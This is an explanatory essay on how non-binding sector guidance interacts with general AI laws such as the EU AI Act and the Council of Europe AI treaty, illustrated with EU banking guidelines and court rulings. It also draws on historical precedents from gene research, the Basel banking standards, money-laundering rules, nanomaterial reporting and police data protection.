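# How sector guidance works alongside general AI laws and treaties

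## What sector guidance and general AI laws are, and how one can affect the other

General artificial intelligence (AI) laws set duties for AI in every field. The main examples are the AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, and the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in the same year. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Sector guidance is the advice that regulators, expert committees and professional bodies write for one field, such as medicine, banking or the courts. Banks and hospitals often base their daily practice on this guidance, and courts and supervisors can give it considerable weight, although it does not bind anyone in the way a law does.

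### The rules that reach one program

A bank might use AI software to rank mortgage applicants. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that tries to align the work of national bank supervisors, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. The 92% figure covers all uses of AI, not only lending.

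The most general text that bears on the program is the treaty, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to later instruments or national law. The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, according to the European law journal eucrim, and in October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty's principles would reach a bank mainly through the Act.

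The AI Act is horizontal, meaning it applies across all sectors. It treats credit assessment software as high-risk, the category that carries its main requirements. A July 2026 revision of the Act postponed those requirements for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported.

Banking law applies in the meantime. It is sectoral, meaning that it covers one field of activity. Two EU directives, which each member state must write into its own law, matter most for the mortgage program. Directive 2014/17 requires mortgage lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, and Directive 2013/36 requires banks to have robust governance and risk control. Neither was written with machine learning in mind. The EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring are more detailed, and the EBA presents them as specifying parts of both directives.

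Two other kinds of document may guide the people who build the program. One is a technical standard, for instance on managing risk or checking data quality. Developers can choose whether to follow it, and doing so may bring legal advantages if the EU has cited the standard. The other is a professional code, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, which is addressed to the individual engineer and not the bank.

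The guidelines, the standard and the code are all soft law, meaning rules or guidance that are not legally binding in themselves. Soft law also includes recommendations and voluntary codes of conduct. However, other texts and institutions can give soft law effects that its authors had no power to give it.

### Five ways in which guidance and general law meet

The most common relation is *filling in*, where guidance sets out what a general legal duty requires in one sector. For example, the duty to assess a borrower's creditworthiness contains no instructions for a bank that leaves the assessment to a model. The EBA's *Explanatory note on Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* describes specific governance requirements for automated models. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on financial risk, summarizes some of them in *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*: a bank should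 document the model's method, assumptions and data, have an approach to detecting and preventing bias, and monitor how automated decisions affect the overall quality of its loans.

*Adoption into law* occurs when a binding act takes over the content of guidance or gives it legal effect by referring to it. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revises the AI Act, extends some relief for small firms to slightly larger ones and needs definitions of both groups. According to its recitals (the explanatory opening), these definitions should match those in two non-binding recommendations that the European Commission issued in 2003 and 2025. The wording of those recommendations now helps determine which firms get the relief.

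*Recognition as equivalent* means that compliance with a sector's own rules counts as compliance with the general rule. The same revision allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for a product where certain EU product laws already provide equivalent protection. Only the requirements of those laws count, so a supervisor's guidelines would not be enough, however thorough. The mortgage program could not benefit because banking law is not one of those laws.

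*Conflict* arises when guidance and the general rule cannot both be followed, or when they point to different conduct. Outright contradiction is rare, so conflict is usually of the second kind. For example, a bank that follows advice to check its model for bias may want to know its applicants' ethnic origin, but EU data protection law forbids processing such data except in listed cases. The 2026 revision of the AI Act eases this tension by giving deployers of high-risk systems, such as the bank, a legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Previously, the Act gave this basis only to providers, the firms that develop such systems or put them on the market.

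*Replacement* happens when a later binding rule leaves earlier guidance without a purpose or effect. If the EU legislature wrote its own detailed rules for automated credit models, and they differed from the EBA's, the EBA's text on that point would lapse in practice even if nobody withdrew it. The term does not cover an authority exchanging its own old guidance for new. For example, the EBA's 2020 loan guidelines took the place of its 2015 guidelines on creditworthiness, but no binding rule was involved.

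The same guidance document can relate to the law in several of these ways over time. It may first explain what a vague legal duty requires, then provide wording for a new law, and become unnecessary once that law applies.

### How non-binding text gains effect

In EU law, the starting point is *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. A Brussels labour court was hearing a dispute between Grimaldi and Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund, and it asked the Court of Justice what effect two Commission recommendations on occupational diseases had. The Court held that recommendations cannot create rights that individuals can rely on before a national court, but that national courts "are bound to take them into consideration" when they decide disputes. This duty is strongest where a recommendation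 helps to interpret national measures that implement it, or where it supplements binding EU law.

A mortgage applicant whom the program turned down could not sue the bank merely for ignoring the EBA's advice on bias. The applicant would need a binding provision, such as the lender's duty to assess creditworthiness properly, and could then ask the judge to interpret that provision in light of the guidelines. "Taking into consideration" the guidelines might require the judge to give reasons for any departure from them, or to do little more than read them. Gentile (2021), writing about two later judgments, found the Court's instructions on the use of soft law unclear.

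Supervisors are the second reason guidance has an effect, and for banks probably the more important one. Article 16 of Regulation 1093/2010, the European Union law that set up the EBA, contains a comply-or-explain rule. The EBA consults the public and weighs costs and benefits where appropriate, then issues guidelines to all national supervisors or all financial institutions. Both groups must "make every effort to comply". Within two months, each national supervisor must confirm that it complies or intends to, or give the EBA its reasons for not doing so. The EBA says this period starts only when the guidelines are on its website in all the EU's official languages. If a supervisor declines to comply, the EBA must publish that fact and may publish the reasons. The EU's authorities for insurance and for securities markets work under parallel rules.

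The duty to explain thus falls on the supervisor, and a bank has to report on its own compliance only if the particular guidelines require it. But once the national supervisor has promised to comply, the bank is subject to the powers of an authority committed to the guidelines. In Luxembourg, for example, the financial supervisor, the CSSF, announced in Circular 22/824 that it applied the loan guidelines and had integrated them into its administrative practice. In the same passage, it cited banks' duties under a binding law of 1993. Disregarding the guidelines is not in itself a legal breach, but a Luxembourg bank that does so risks being found to have broken the 1993 law.

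### The limits that the Court set in 2021

French banks went to court over how far this pressure may go. In 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. Banks were to define a target market, test the product, monitor it and correct any problems. In September 2017 the French supervisor, the ACPR, posted a notice that it complied with the guidelines and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation (FBF) asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the notice, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue such guidelines. The judges noted that, apart from the mortgage directive, none of the laws the EBA had cited contained a provision on the governance of retail products.

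The Court of Justice of the European Union settled three points in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021).

- Nobody can bring a direct action to annul guidelines of this kind, because they have no binding legal effects. Their wording is mostly non-mandatory and supervisors may depart from them if they give reasons. The legislature had conferred on the EBA only "a power to exhort and to persuade".
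- The Court can still review whether guidelines are valid if a national court refers the question in a genuine dispute. EU law does not require the challenger to show that the guidelines concern it directly and individually.
- The EBA may issue guidelines only to the extent that the legislature has expressly provided, and courts must review this strictly. Lack of binding force does not soften the review.

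The Court stated a strict test and found that the guidelines passed it. The judges reasoned that a bank that sells badly designed products risks claims and penalties, so rules on product design could count as part of the robust governance that Directive 2013/36 requires. This is a generous reading of a general duty, and the Court could have decided otherwise. Advocate General Michal Bobek had advised the judges, in an independent opinion before the ruling, to declare the guidelines invalid, according to the Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-911/19* (2021). One case note, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, describes the reasoning as "rather ambiguous", since a lack of binding effects normally rules out judicial review.

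The remaining route to judicial review depends on national judges. Quelhas recounts in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that the FBF later brought a second case against EBA guidelines before the Conseil d'État, which decided it without referring any questions to the Court of Justice.

### Which text prevails

When guidance differs from a binding act, the act takes precedence, because an authority such as the EBA can issue guidelines only with a legislature's permission and within the limits it sets. The Court of Justice of the European Union observed that an unrestricted power to issue guidelines would upset the division of powers between the EU's institutions. It added that the legislature may always adopt binding standards that differ from the EBA's guidelines, which must then be disregarded. Guidance therefore cannot loosen a law, and a bank that followed all the EBA's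 guidelines but fell short of the AI Act would still be in breach of the Act.

Lawyers often invoke the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, or *lex specialis* for short, under which a special rule prevails over a general one when both are binding and of the same rank. The rationale is that a legislature that has dealt with a particular situation probably meant that treatment to hold, even where a broader rule also applies. The maxim does not extend to guidance, so the AI Act would prevail over the EBA's guidelines even though the guidelines are more specific about credit models.

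Even between binding texts, the maxim can be hard to apply to AI because it is not obvious which law is the special one. Banking law is more specific about the sector and the AI Act is more specific about the technology, so one can argue for either.

EU legislators have therefore written several of the answers into the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the revised Act, includes a clause that leaves the EU's data protection laws unaffected, apart from stated exceptions. For many products the Act applies "in conjunction with" the sector's own law, so a manufacturer must satisfy both. The maxim *lex specialis* matters where the drafters left a gap and a person cannot obey both texts at once. It does not apply when obeying both is possible but expensive.

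### The case for soft law and the case against it

Supporters of soft law most often argue that it is faster, and the mortgage program supports their case. The EBA had guidelines covering automated credit models in 2020, whereas the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and its requirements for credit assessment will not apply until December 2027. The EBA could also replace its own 2015 text without waiting for a new law. But non-binding texts can be late too, and when a law relies on them for its detail, their delay holds up the law. In the recitals to the 2026 revision of the AI Act, the European Union lists the late preparation of technical standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

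A second argument for soft law is expertise. Bank supervisors see many credit models and can write about documentation or monitoring in terms that a parliament could hardly draft. They also learn from the firms they consult, which raises the worry about capture, the fear that an industry will shape the rules meant to restrain it. Under Article 16, the EBA seeks advice, where appropriate, from a Banking Stakeholder Group, whose members can use this role both to share knowledge and to lobby. The loan guidelines do not look like a text that banks dictated. In *EBF, ESBG, EACB and EAPB concerns on the EBA Guidelines*, which the Norwegian industry association Finans Norge published, four European bank federations complained of their "far-reaching impact" and doubted that many requirements were feasible. This is weak evidence, though, because an industry can win most of what it wants and still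 protest about the rest.

Soft law is also easier to adopt across borders. States can endorse a recommendation without ratifying it, and a professional body can publish a code for members in dozens of countries. The AI treaty, by contrast, received one ratification in its first two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Grimaldi* that EU institutions generally use recommendations when they lack the power to adopt binding measures or think stricter rules inappropriate. Supporters value soft law because it can be used where binding law cannot, while critics see it as a way around limits that the member states imposed on purpose. Belgium made that complaint in 2014, when it asked the EU courts to annul a Commission recommendation on gambling as a disguised directive. It lost because the courts cannot annul a recommendation.

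The most familiar weakness of sector guidance is enforcement. Guidance gives individuals no rights, supervisors may opt out of it, and the penalty for opting out is publicity. How much this matters depends on the sector. A bank's supervisor can withdraw its licence, so guidance can still change what the bank does even though it isn't binding. A software firm selling outside any supervised field has far less reason to follow a voluntary code.

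The objection about democratic control is harder to answer, and it becomes stronger as soft law becomes more effective. Elected legislators vote on the AI Act and the banking directives. The EBA's guidelines need only the approval of its Board of Supervisors, and under Article 16 the European Parliament learns of them through a report. If supervisors and courts then treat the guidelines as the normal meaning of the law, unelected officials have settled questions such as how carefully a bank must look for bias before it refuses someone a mortgage. The strict review that the Court promised in 2021 is only a partial remedy, because it lets judges examine whether an authority stayed within its powers, not whether its advice was good.

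## Gene technology, banking, money laundering and nanotechnology, 1975 to 2013

Scientists, regulators and governments wrote guidance for new or risky activities long before AI, and some of it is old enough to judge. Four cases differ mainly in the pressure to follow the guidance. In American gene research, that pressure came from grant money. Bank supervisors turned their capital standards into binding rules, and states that ignored the standards on money laundering risked worse access to foreign finance. Firms faced no comparable pressure to join the first reporting schemes for nanotechnology, and few did.

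### Gene technology: rules attached to research grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some worried that an experiment might turn a harmless bacterium into one that spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford molecular biologist Paul Berg asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that precautions should match the suspected risk of each experiment. These could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a weakened bacterium that could not survive outside the lab.

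Researchers kept to the pause, which lasted seven months. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history by Cook-Deegan for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation. On the day the Asilomar meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director later in 1975, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements from Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He had an interest in saying so, because he was explaining why the NIH had issued its guidelines before finishing an environmental study that the law arguably required. Still, it is plausible that researchers racing for discoveries will keep to a seven-month pause more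 readily than to an open-ended agreement.

The NIH guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson called them "guidelines, not regulations", and most of their provisions used the word "should". The NIH could enforce them because it controlled research money. The NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded. The condition later extended to experiments that a university paid for itself. According to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a ruling by the health department's appeals body, the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research that an institution sponsored if it received any NIH support.

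The ruling concerned a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whom Cook-Deegan names as Martin Cline. In 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission from his university or the NIH. The NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding, and the board upheld the penalty. Cline also resigned as department chair and lost several grants early. But he had also broken binding rules on research with human subjects, which Cook-Deegan considers the more serious violation, so the case does not show what penalty a breach of the guidelines alone would have brought.

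Two milder cases suggest that the threat to funding mattered more than actual punishment. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the cloned material and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and the investigators took no further action. The NIH also put a Harvard biologist's recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months because some paperwork was missing from its files. He turned out to have followed the guidelines throughout.

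This system did not cover private companies without federal grants. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend it to them, and members of Congress introduced a dozen bills over two years. Scientists' organisations lobbied against the bills, and none reached the floor of either house. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a report to Congress, reports that most industries nevertheless chose to follow the guidelines. They may have wanted to keep the bills from passing, or to avoid a patchwork of local rules, since several states and towns had already adopted their own ordinances. The NIH had no authority over these companies, so their compliance is harder to verify than the universities'.

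The guidelines are also a partial exception to the usual claim that soft law adapts quickly. Fredrickson admitted that they needed revision within six months, but the NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and the new version took effect only in January 1979. The NIH then relaxed them repeatedly as fears faded. In 1981 it exempted most work with the laboratory bacterium used in about 80% of the studies. Two scientists proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By then, many of those involved already thought the original risk estimates were exaggerated.

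European legislators chose binding law instead. Two 1990 directives required laboratories to notify national authorities of work with genetically modified micro-organisms, and firms to obtain consent before releasing or selling modified organisms. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, generally requires exporters to obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of living modified organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed. These rules apply even to companies that never apply for a research grant, which the NIH could not bind.

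### Banking: standards that the supervisors wrote for themselves

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on a minimum level of capital for international banks. Capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. A bank had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. A $100 business loan counted in full, so it required $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage counted at half its value and required $4, while a loan to the government of a rich country could count as zero.

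The accord was not a treaty, and the committee had no power to impose it. But the people who negotiated it ran the authorities that would apply it. European legislators wrote its main contents into directives in 1989, US regulators put them into their own capital rules, and many countries outside the committee copied them. A bank that fell short was then breaking binding rules rather than just ignoring advice from Basel.

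Adoption alone did not show how faithfully each state had copied the text. The committee began checking this systematically in 2012, after agreeing on Basel III, a third and stricter set of standards. Review teams compare a member's rules with the Basel text, part by part, and publish the grades. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* lists 28 member jurisdictions that together hold 90% of the world's banking assets.

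In the December 2014 review of the European Union, the reviewers found eight of 14 parts compliant and four largely compliant. The National Law Review identified the two failures. The reviewers graded large banks' use of their own models to estimate credit risk as materially non-compliant. They gave the lowest grade to the treatment of the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract fails to pay. EU law exempted banks from holding capital against part of that risk when they dealt with certain customers.

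The Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall because key provisions were missing. Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards* noted that no member had received a worse overall grade up to then. The United States was "largely compliant", although its rules also departed from the Basel text on derivatives. The committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* welcomed the EU's commitment to move closer to the standards, but the committee could not compel it to do so, and European banks that used the derivatives exemption were acting legally.

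Supervisors could therefore make banks follow whichever parts of the Basel standards the legislature had adopted, and they did. But adopting all of them was a political choice, and the only penalty for leaving something out was a bad grade. The EU still received one of the top two grades on 12 of the 14 parts, a high level of agreement for a text that nobody had to accept. This count overstates the EU's compliance, however, because the other two parts covered some of the largest risks that banks run.

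### Money laundering: peer review with a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, issues 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing. It asks states, for instance, to criminalise laundering and to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but a state that fails to implement them can end up on a public list, as the trade site CoinGeek notes.

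The list puts pressure on states through foreign banks. When the FATF names a state as deficient, these banks check payments to and from it more closely, partly because their own supervisors expect them to. Transfers become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop dealing with the country's banks altogether. This hurts firms and households there, which gives them good reason to press their government for reform. A state outside the FATF can suffer in the same way, since it needs access to foreign banks even if it had no say in the recommendations.

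A mutual evaluation, in which experts from other states examine a country's system, comes before any listing. In *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, the FATF separates technical compliance, which concerns laws and powers, from effectiveness, which concerns whether they work. Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022) cites the FATF's own finding that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations in their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But many countries still had difficulty investigating and prosecuting large cross-border cases, or stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies.

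A rise of 40 percentage points in about ten years is impressive for non-binding standards. We cannot tell from the figures how much of it came from the fear of being listed, because those governments also received advice, training and pressure from lenders and allies. The gap between law and practice is easier to explain. A government that wants to stay off the list can pass a statute within months, and evaluators can check the statute by reading it. Building a police unit that can trace money through five countries takes years, and its success is much harder to measure.

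The pressure has also harmed people who had nothing to do with crime. Some banks have closed the accounts of charities, money-transfer firms and small banks in poor countries because checking them cost more than the business was worth, a practice known as de-risking. Migrants then find it harder to send money home, and aid groups struggle to pay staff in conflict zones. Governments have also used the rules on terrorist financing to restrict non-profit organisations they disliked. The FATF began its own study of these effects in 2021. It is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to the recommendations, since banks also close accounts because of sanctions, low profits or fear of fines. But banks clearly have an incentive to turn customers away, because they can be punished for keeping a risky customer and are rarely punished for refusing a harmless one.

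### Nanotechnology: voluntary reports, then a compulsory register

Nanomaterials are made of particles so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In the 2000s, manufacturers were already putting them into sunscreens, textiles and paints, while regulators knew little about which materials were on sale or whether they were dangerous.

In February 2008, the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research to the member states. The code asked researchers, funders and companies to respect principles such as precaution, sustainability and accountability. As with the recommendations in the *Grimaldi* case, nobody had to adopt it. Any effect is hard to detect because the principles were broad enough that a laboratory could endorse them without changing much. Voluntary reporting schemes are easier to assess because one can count the reports.

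Britain's environment ministry, Defra, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials in September 2006. It wanted to learn about the materials' properties so that it could judge what controls might be appropriate (Defra, 2009). Firms that reported were therefore helping the government decide whether to regulate them, and they got little in return. The ministry had received 37 replies when it consulted on its plan for the scheme, but by May 2008 the scheme itself had drawn nine submissions, seven from industry and two from universities (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total had risen to eleven by the next quarterly report (CSEP Library, 2009).

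The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a larger programme in 2008, with a basic part, in which companies reported what they already knew, and an in-depth part, in which they would help to produce new test data. The EPA asked for basic reports by 29 July 2008 and had heard from 16 companies and trade associations by then. By December, 29 had responded, covering 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report* quotes the agency's verdict that the programme "can be considered successful".

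Critics interpreted the same numbers differently. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* said that the reports covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the EPA thought were probably in commercial production. The reports contained little safety information, and companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they submitted. Denison, a scientist at the same organisation, recalled that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged the EPA years earlier to prepare mandatory rules as a backstop. The EPA had not done so, and companies that did not take part faced no consequence.

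Companies that did report may have taken a legal risk. Technology Law Source's *Interim report lukewarm response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) noted that the EPA had found 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new chemicals, so their makers might have had to notify the agency before production. A careful company lawyer could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to report.

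The EPA's assessment of the voluntary scheme later moved towards that of its critics. When it proposed a compulsory reporting rule, the EPA (2015) cited its estimate that the scheme had covered only about 10% of the nanomaterials that might be on the market. The scheme's failure thus helped to justify a binding rule, though the agency took about six years to get from its interim report of January 2009 to a proposal. The rule that followed generally excuses firms from repeating information they had already volunteered (eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations).

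France made reporting mandatory from the start. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form has had to declare it, according to ANSES, the French agency that manages the register. The Food Packaging Forum reported that 933 declarants filed 3,409 declarations in the first round. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *French nanomaterials register triples in second year* (2014) put the next year's total at 10,417. Such a large increase probably means that many firms, especially distributors, had not known of the duty or had ignored it in the first year.

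Comparing France's 933 participants with the 29 in the American scheme overstates the advantage of compulsion. France required declarations from every firm along the supply chain, so one material could appear many times. The French declarations covered between 243 and 422 substances, two to three and a half times the 123 materials in the American scheme, and the two agencies counted differently. Compulsion also did not guarantee good data, since the French agency discarded 633 of the first 3,409 declarations as erroneous. Even so, the French register covered more substances in its first round than the EPA had collected in almost a year of persuasion, although France has a much smaller economy than the United States.

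### How far the cases can be compared

Scholars of technology regulation have repeatedly drawn on these cases. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott looked to earlier technologies for lessons on overseeing nanotechnology. By 2020, nanotechnology had become a precedent too. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) introduced a set of studies, with separate articles on nanotechnology and the life sciences, that ASU Law describes as a search for what had and had not worked in soft law. *Learning from Technology Governance* uses biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to draw 15 lessons for quantum technology. Because these studies rely on the same few cases and involve some of the same scholars, their agreement is weaker support than it might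 appear.

The main objection to all such comparisons is that the fields differed in how many people regulators had to persuade and how easily anyone could check on them. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He attributes the success of the Asilomar pause partly to a relatively small research community that agreed on the risks and was debating narrow technical questions. Authorities can also monitor gene research because it involves cell cultures and patients. Encryption, by contrast, is mostly software and knowledge, and US export controls failed to keep it from people determined to get it.

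The history of gene technology supports this objection. By the 2010s a cheaper and more precise method of editing genes had spread to many more laboratories, and the questions had become ethical as well as technical. Scientists again called for restraint, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had broken ministry regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence. Other researchers knew of his work and did not stop him. The norms and rules he ignored were arguably clearer than those of 1975.

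The money laundering results also fit the objection. States improved most on their statutes, which evaluators can easily inspect, and least on the hidden conduct that the statutes are supposed to prevent. Banking is far easier to supervise, because a limited number of licensed firms must report regularly to their supervisors. Few regulators of other industries start with that advantage.

But results also varied within a single field, so differences between fields cannot explain everything. The British, American and French schemes all covered nanomaterials, which are equally hard to detect in finished products in all three countries. Responses still differed greatly after allowing for the counting problems, and the most obvious reason is that French firms had a legal duty to report. In American gene research, the same guidelines applied to the same kind of experiment in universities and companies,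 but only the universities stood to lose federal grants. Companies mostly complied anyway, which suggests that a credible prospect of legislation can sometimes substitute for a sanction. The British and American nanotechnology schemes had neither, since neither government had a compulsory rule ready if firms did not take part.

Vermeer doubts that a voluntary AI pause could succeed without agreement on the risks. He points to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which even many of its signatories ignored. His doubt applies less to banks and other firms that already answer to a supervisor.

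## Data protection, 1981 to 2018: a general treaty with sector recommendations

The closest precedent for the AI treaty is the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, usually called Convention 108, which governments began to sign in January 1981. The Council of Europe then wrote recommendations that each applied the convention to one field. Its recommendation on police files became a condition for exchanging police data across borders, and a survey 25 years later gives some idea of what it achieved.

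### One convention and a recommendation for each sector

Convention 108 is short and applies to both companies and public bodies. A state that ratifies it must have laws that require organisations to collect personal data fairly and for specified purposes, keep the data accurate and secure, and let people see and correct the data about them. The convention does not specify what these duties involve in a hospital or a police station. Article 9 lets states depart from several of these duties where necessary to suppress crime or protect state security.

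The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, issued detailed guidance for particular sectors in a series of recommendations. The first, on medical data banks, dates from 23 January 1981, five days before the data protection convention. Recommendations on research and statistics, direct marketing and social security followed by 1986, then one on the police in 1987 and one on employment in 1989. The committee that oversees the convention described this as a strategy in which the convention lays down general principles and recommendations elaborate them for each sector. Its opinion appears in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (87) 15 of the Committee of Ministers* (2004), a compilation of the police recommendation and three official reviews of it.

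The drafters thus planned from the start for sector guidance to add detail to the general law. But the recommendations went to every member state, and only eleven states had ratified the convention by March 1992, so some governments had detailed advice on applying a treaty that did not yet bind them.

### The police recommendation of 1987

Police files needed separate treatment because a government could have read Article 9's exception for crime as permission to exempt most of what its police stored. Cannataci and Caruana (2014), in *Recommendation R (87) 15*, a study for the Council of Europe, recount that many of the experts came to the drafting meetings with police or security officials, who wanted to collect data for general purposes. The experts insisted that even the police should have a distinct purpose for each collection, and prevailed after strenuous negotiations. Cannataci belonged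 to the expert group in those years, so this is partly a participant's account.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (87) 15 of the Committee of Ministers* (1987) has eight principles:

1. An independent authority outside the police should supervise police files, and the police should notify it of them.
2. Police should collect only the data they need to prevent a real danger or suppress a specific offence, unless specific legislation allows more. They should not collect data on people solely because of their race, religion, sexual behaviour or lawful politics. If they gather data secretly and keep them, they should tell the person, where practicable, once this no longer harms their work.
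3. Stored data should be accurate as far as possible, and police should keep facts apart from opinions.
4. Police should use the data only for police purposes, subject to the rules on sharing.
5. They should pass data to other authorities, companies or foreign police only under set conditions.
6. People should be able to see and correct their data, and to appeal if the police refuse.
7. Police should delete data they no longer need.
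8. They should keep the data secure.

Four governments reserved the right not to comply with some or all of the text. Ireland's reservation covered all of it, and Germany's covered the limit on collection. Britain's covered the duty to tell people about secretly gathered data and the ban on collecting data solely because of traits such as race. Switzerland, which also abstained, had lifted its reservation by 1994, and Ireland narrowed its own to three provisions in 1997. But a British minister told Parliament there were "no plans to lift these reservations", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 06 June 1995 vol 261 c121W* (1995).

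States usually enter reservations to treaties, since a non-binding text gives them little to opt out of. So these governments probably expected that courts or later agreements would give the recommendation more weight, and that happened within three years.

### How Schengen made the recommendation a condition

In June 1990 Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Schengen Implementing Convention, which set out how they would abolish checks at their shared borders. To compensate, their police would share a database, the Schengen Information System, with alerts including those on wanted people, missing people and stolen cars.

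Before the Schengen convention took effect, Article 117 required each state to adopt national rules for data in this system that gave at least the protection of Convention 108 and were "in accordance with" Recommendation R(87)15. States could not exchange the data until those rules were in force in the countries involved. Article 129 set a similar standard for other police cooperation. Under Article 115, the body supervising the central database only had to take the recommendation into account. The 1995 convention that founded Europol, the EU's police agency, also used this weaker wording.

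The recommendation became law within Schengen by reference, with its text unchanged, and remained non-binding for states outside. A Schengen government that ignored it risked leaving its police without access to the shared alerts. The NIH's gene research guidelines had worked similarly, since laboratories followed them to keep their grants.

The legal duty still left room for argument. Many principles contain phrases such as "as far as possible", so states could comply in quite different ways. It was also unclear whether Germany had to follow the limit on collection, because it had reserved the right to ignore it but Article 117 made no exception for reservations. Caruana and Mifsud Bonnici (2007), in *R (87) 15*, were cautious about how far the promise had been kept. They wrote that the recommendation "became (or was expected to become)" the de facto standard for European police.

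### A recommendation that became hard to change

In 1992 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for a binding convention on police data. The data protection experts advised against it for the time being. States were still ratifying Convention 108, and the experts thought a recommendation would be quicker to write and easier to adapt as circumstances changed.

The police recommendation was hard to adapt. In 1993 experts from 16 countries reported on how it was working, and most of the requests for changes came from Germany and Britain. Cannataci, who wrote the resulting review, warned against opening a "Pandora's box". Four years later Patijn, a Dutch expert, pointed out that the Schengen and Europol conventions both referred to the recommendation, so changing it would, at least formally, mean changing them too.

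Patijn nevertheless described the text as dated. In the early 1980s the police had mainly held data about crime suspects. By 1998 they were also building files of unconfirmed intelligence, storing DNA and considering whether to search for suspects by matching their files with public data. He proposed that the experts leave the text unchanged and consider an additional instrument. The Council of Europe's third review, in 2002, proposed neither a revision nor a new recommendation. It concluded that states could deal with new developments by interpreting the existing principles in light of their purpose.

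The references in the two conventions gave the police recommendation legal force but made it harder to revise. Several experts also feared that a revision would weaken the principles, and they would have feared this even without Schengen. The Committee of Ministers replaced its medical recommendation in 1997 and its employment recommendation in 2015, but the police principles kept their 1987 wording.

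A 2008 EU decision covered only the data that police forces exchanged between member states. Directive 2016/680, which member states had to apply from May 2018, also covers the files that police keep for domestic use. It includes several ideas from the 1987 recommendation, including independent supervision, time limits for storage and the separation of facts from personal assessments. It adds others, such as a duty to report data breaches and limits on decisions made solely by computer.

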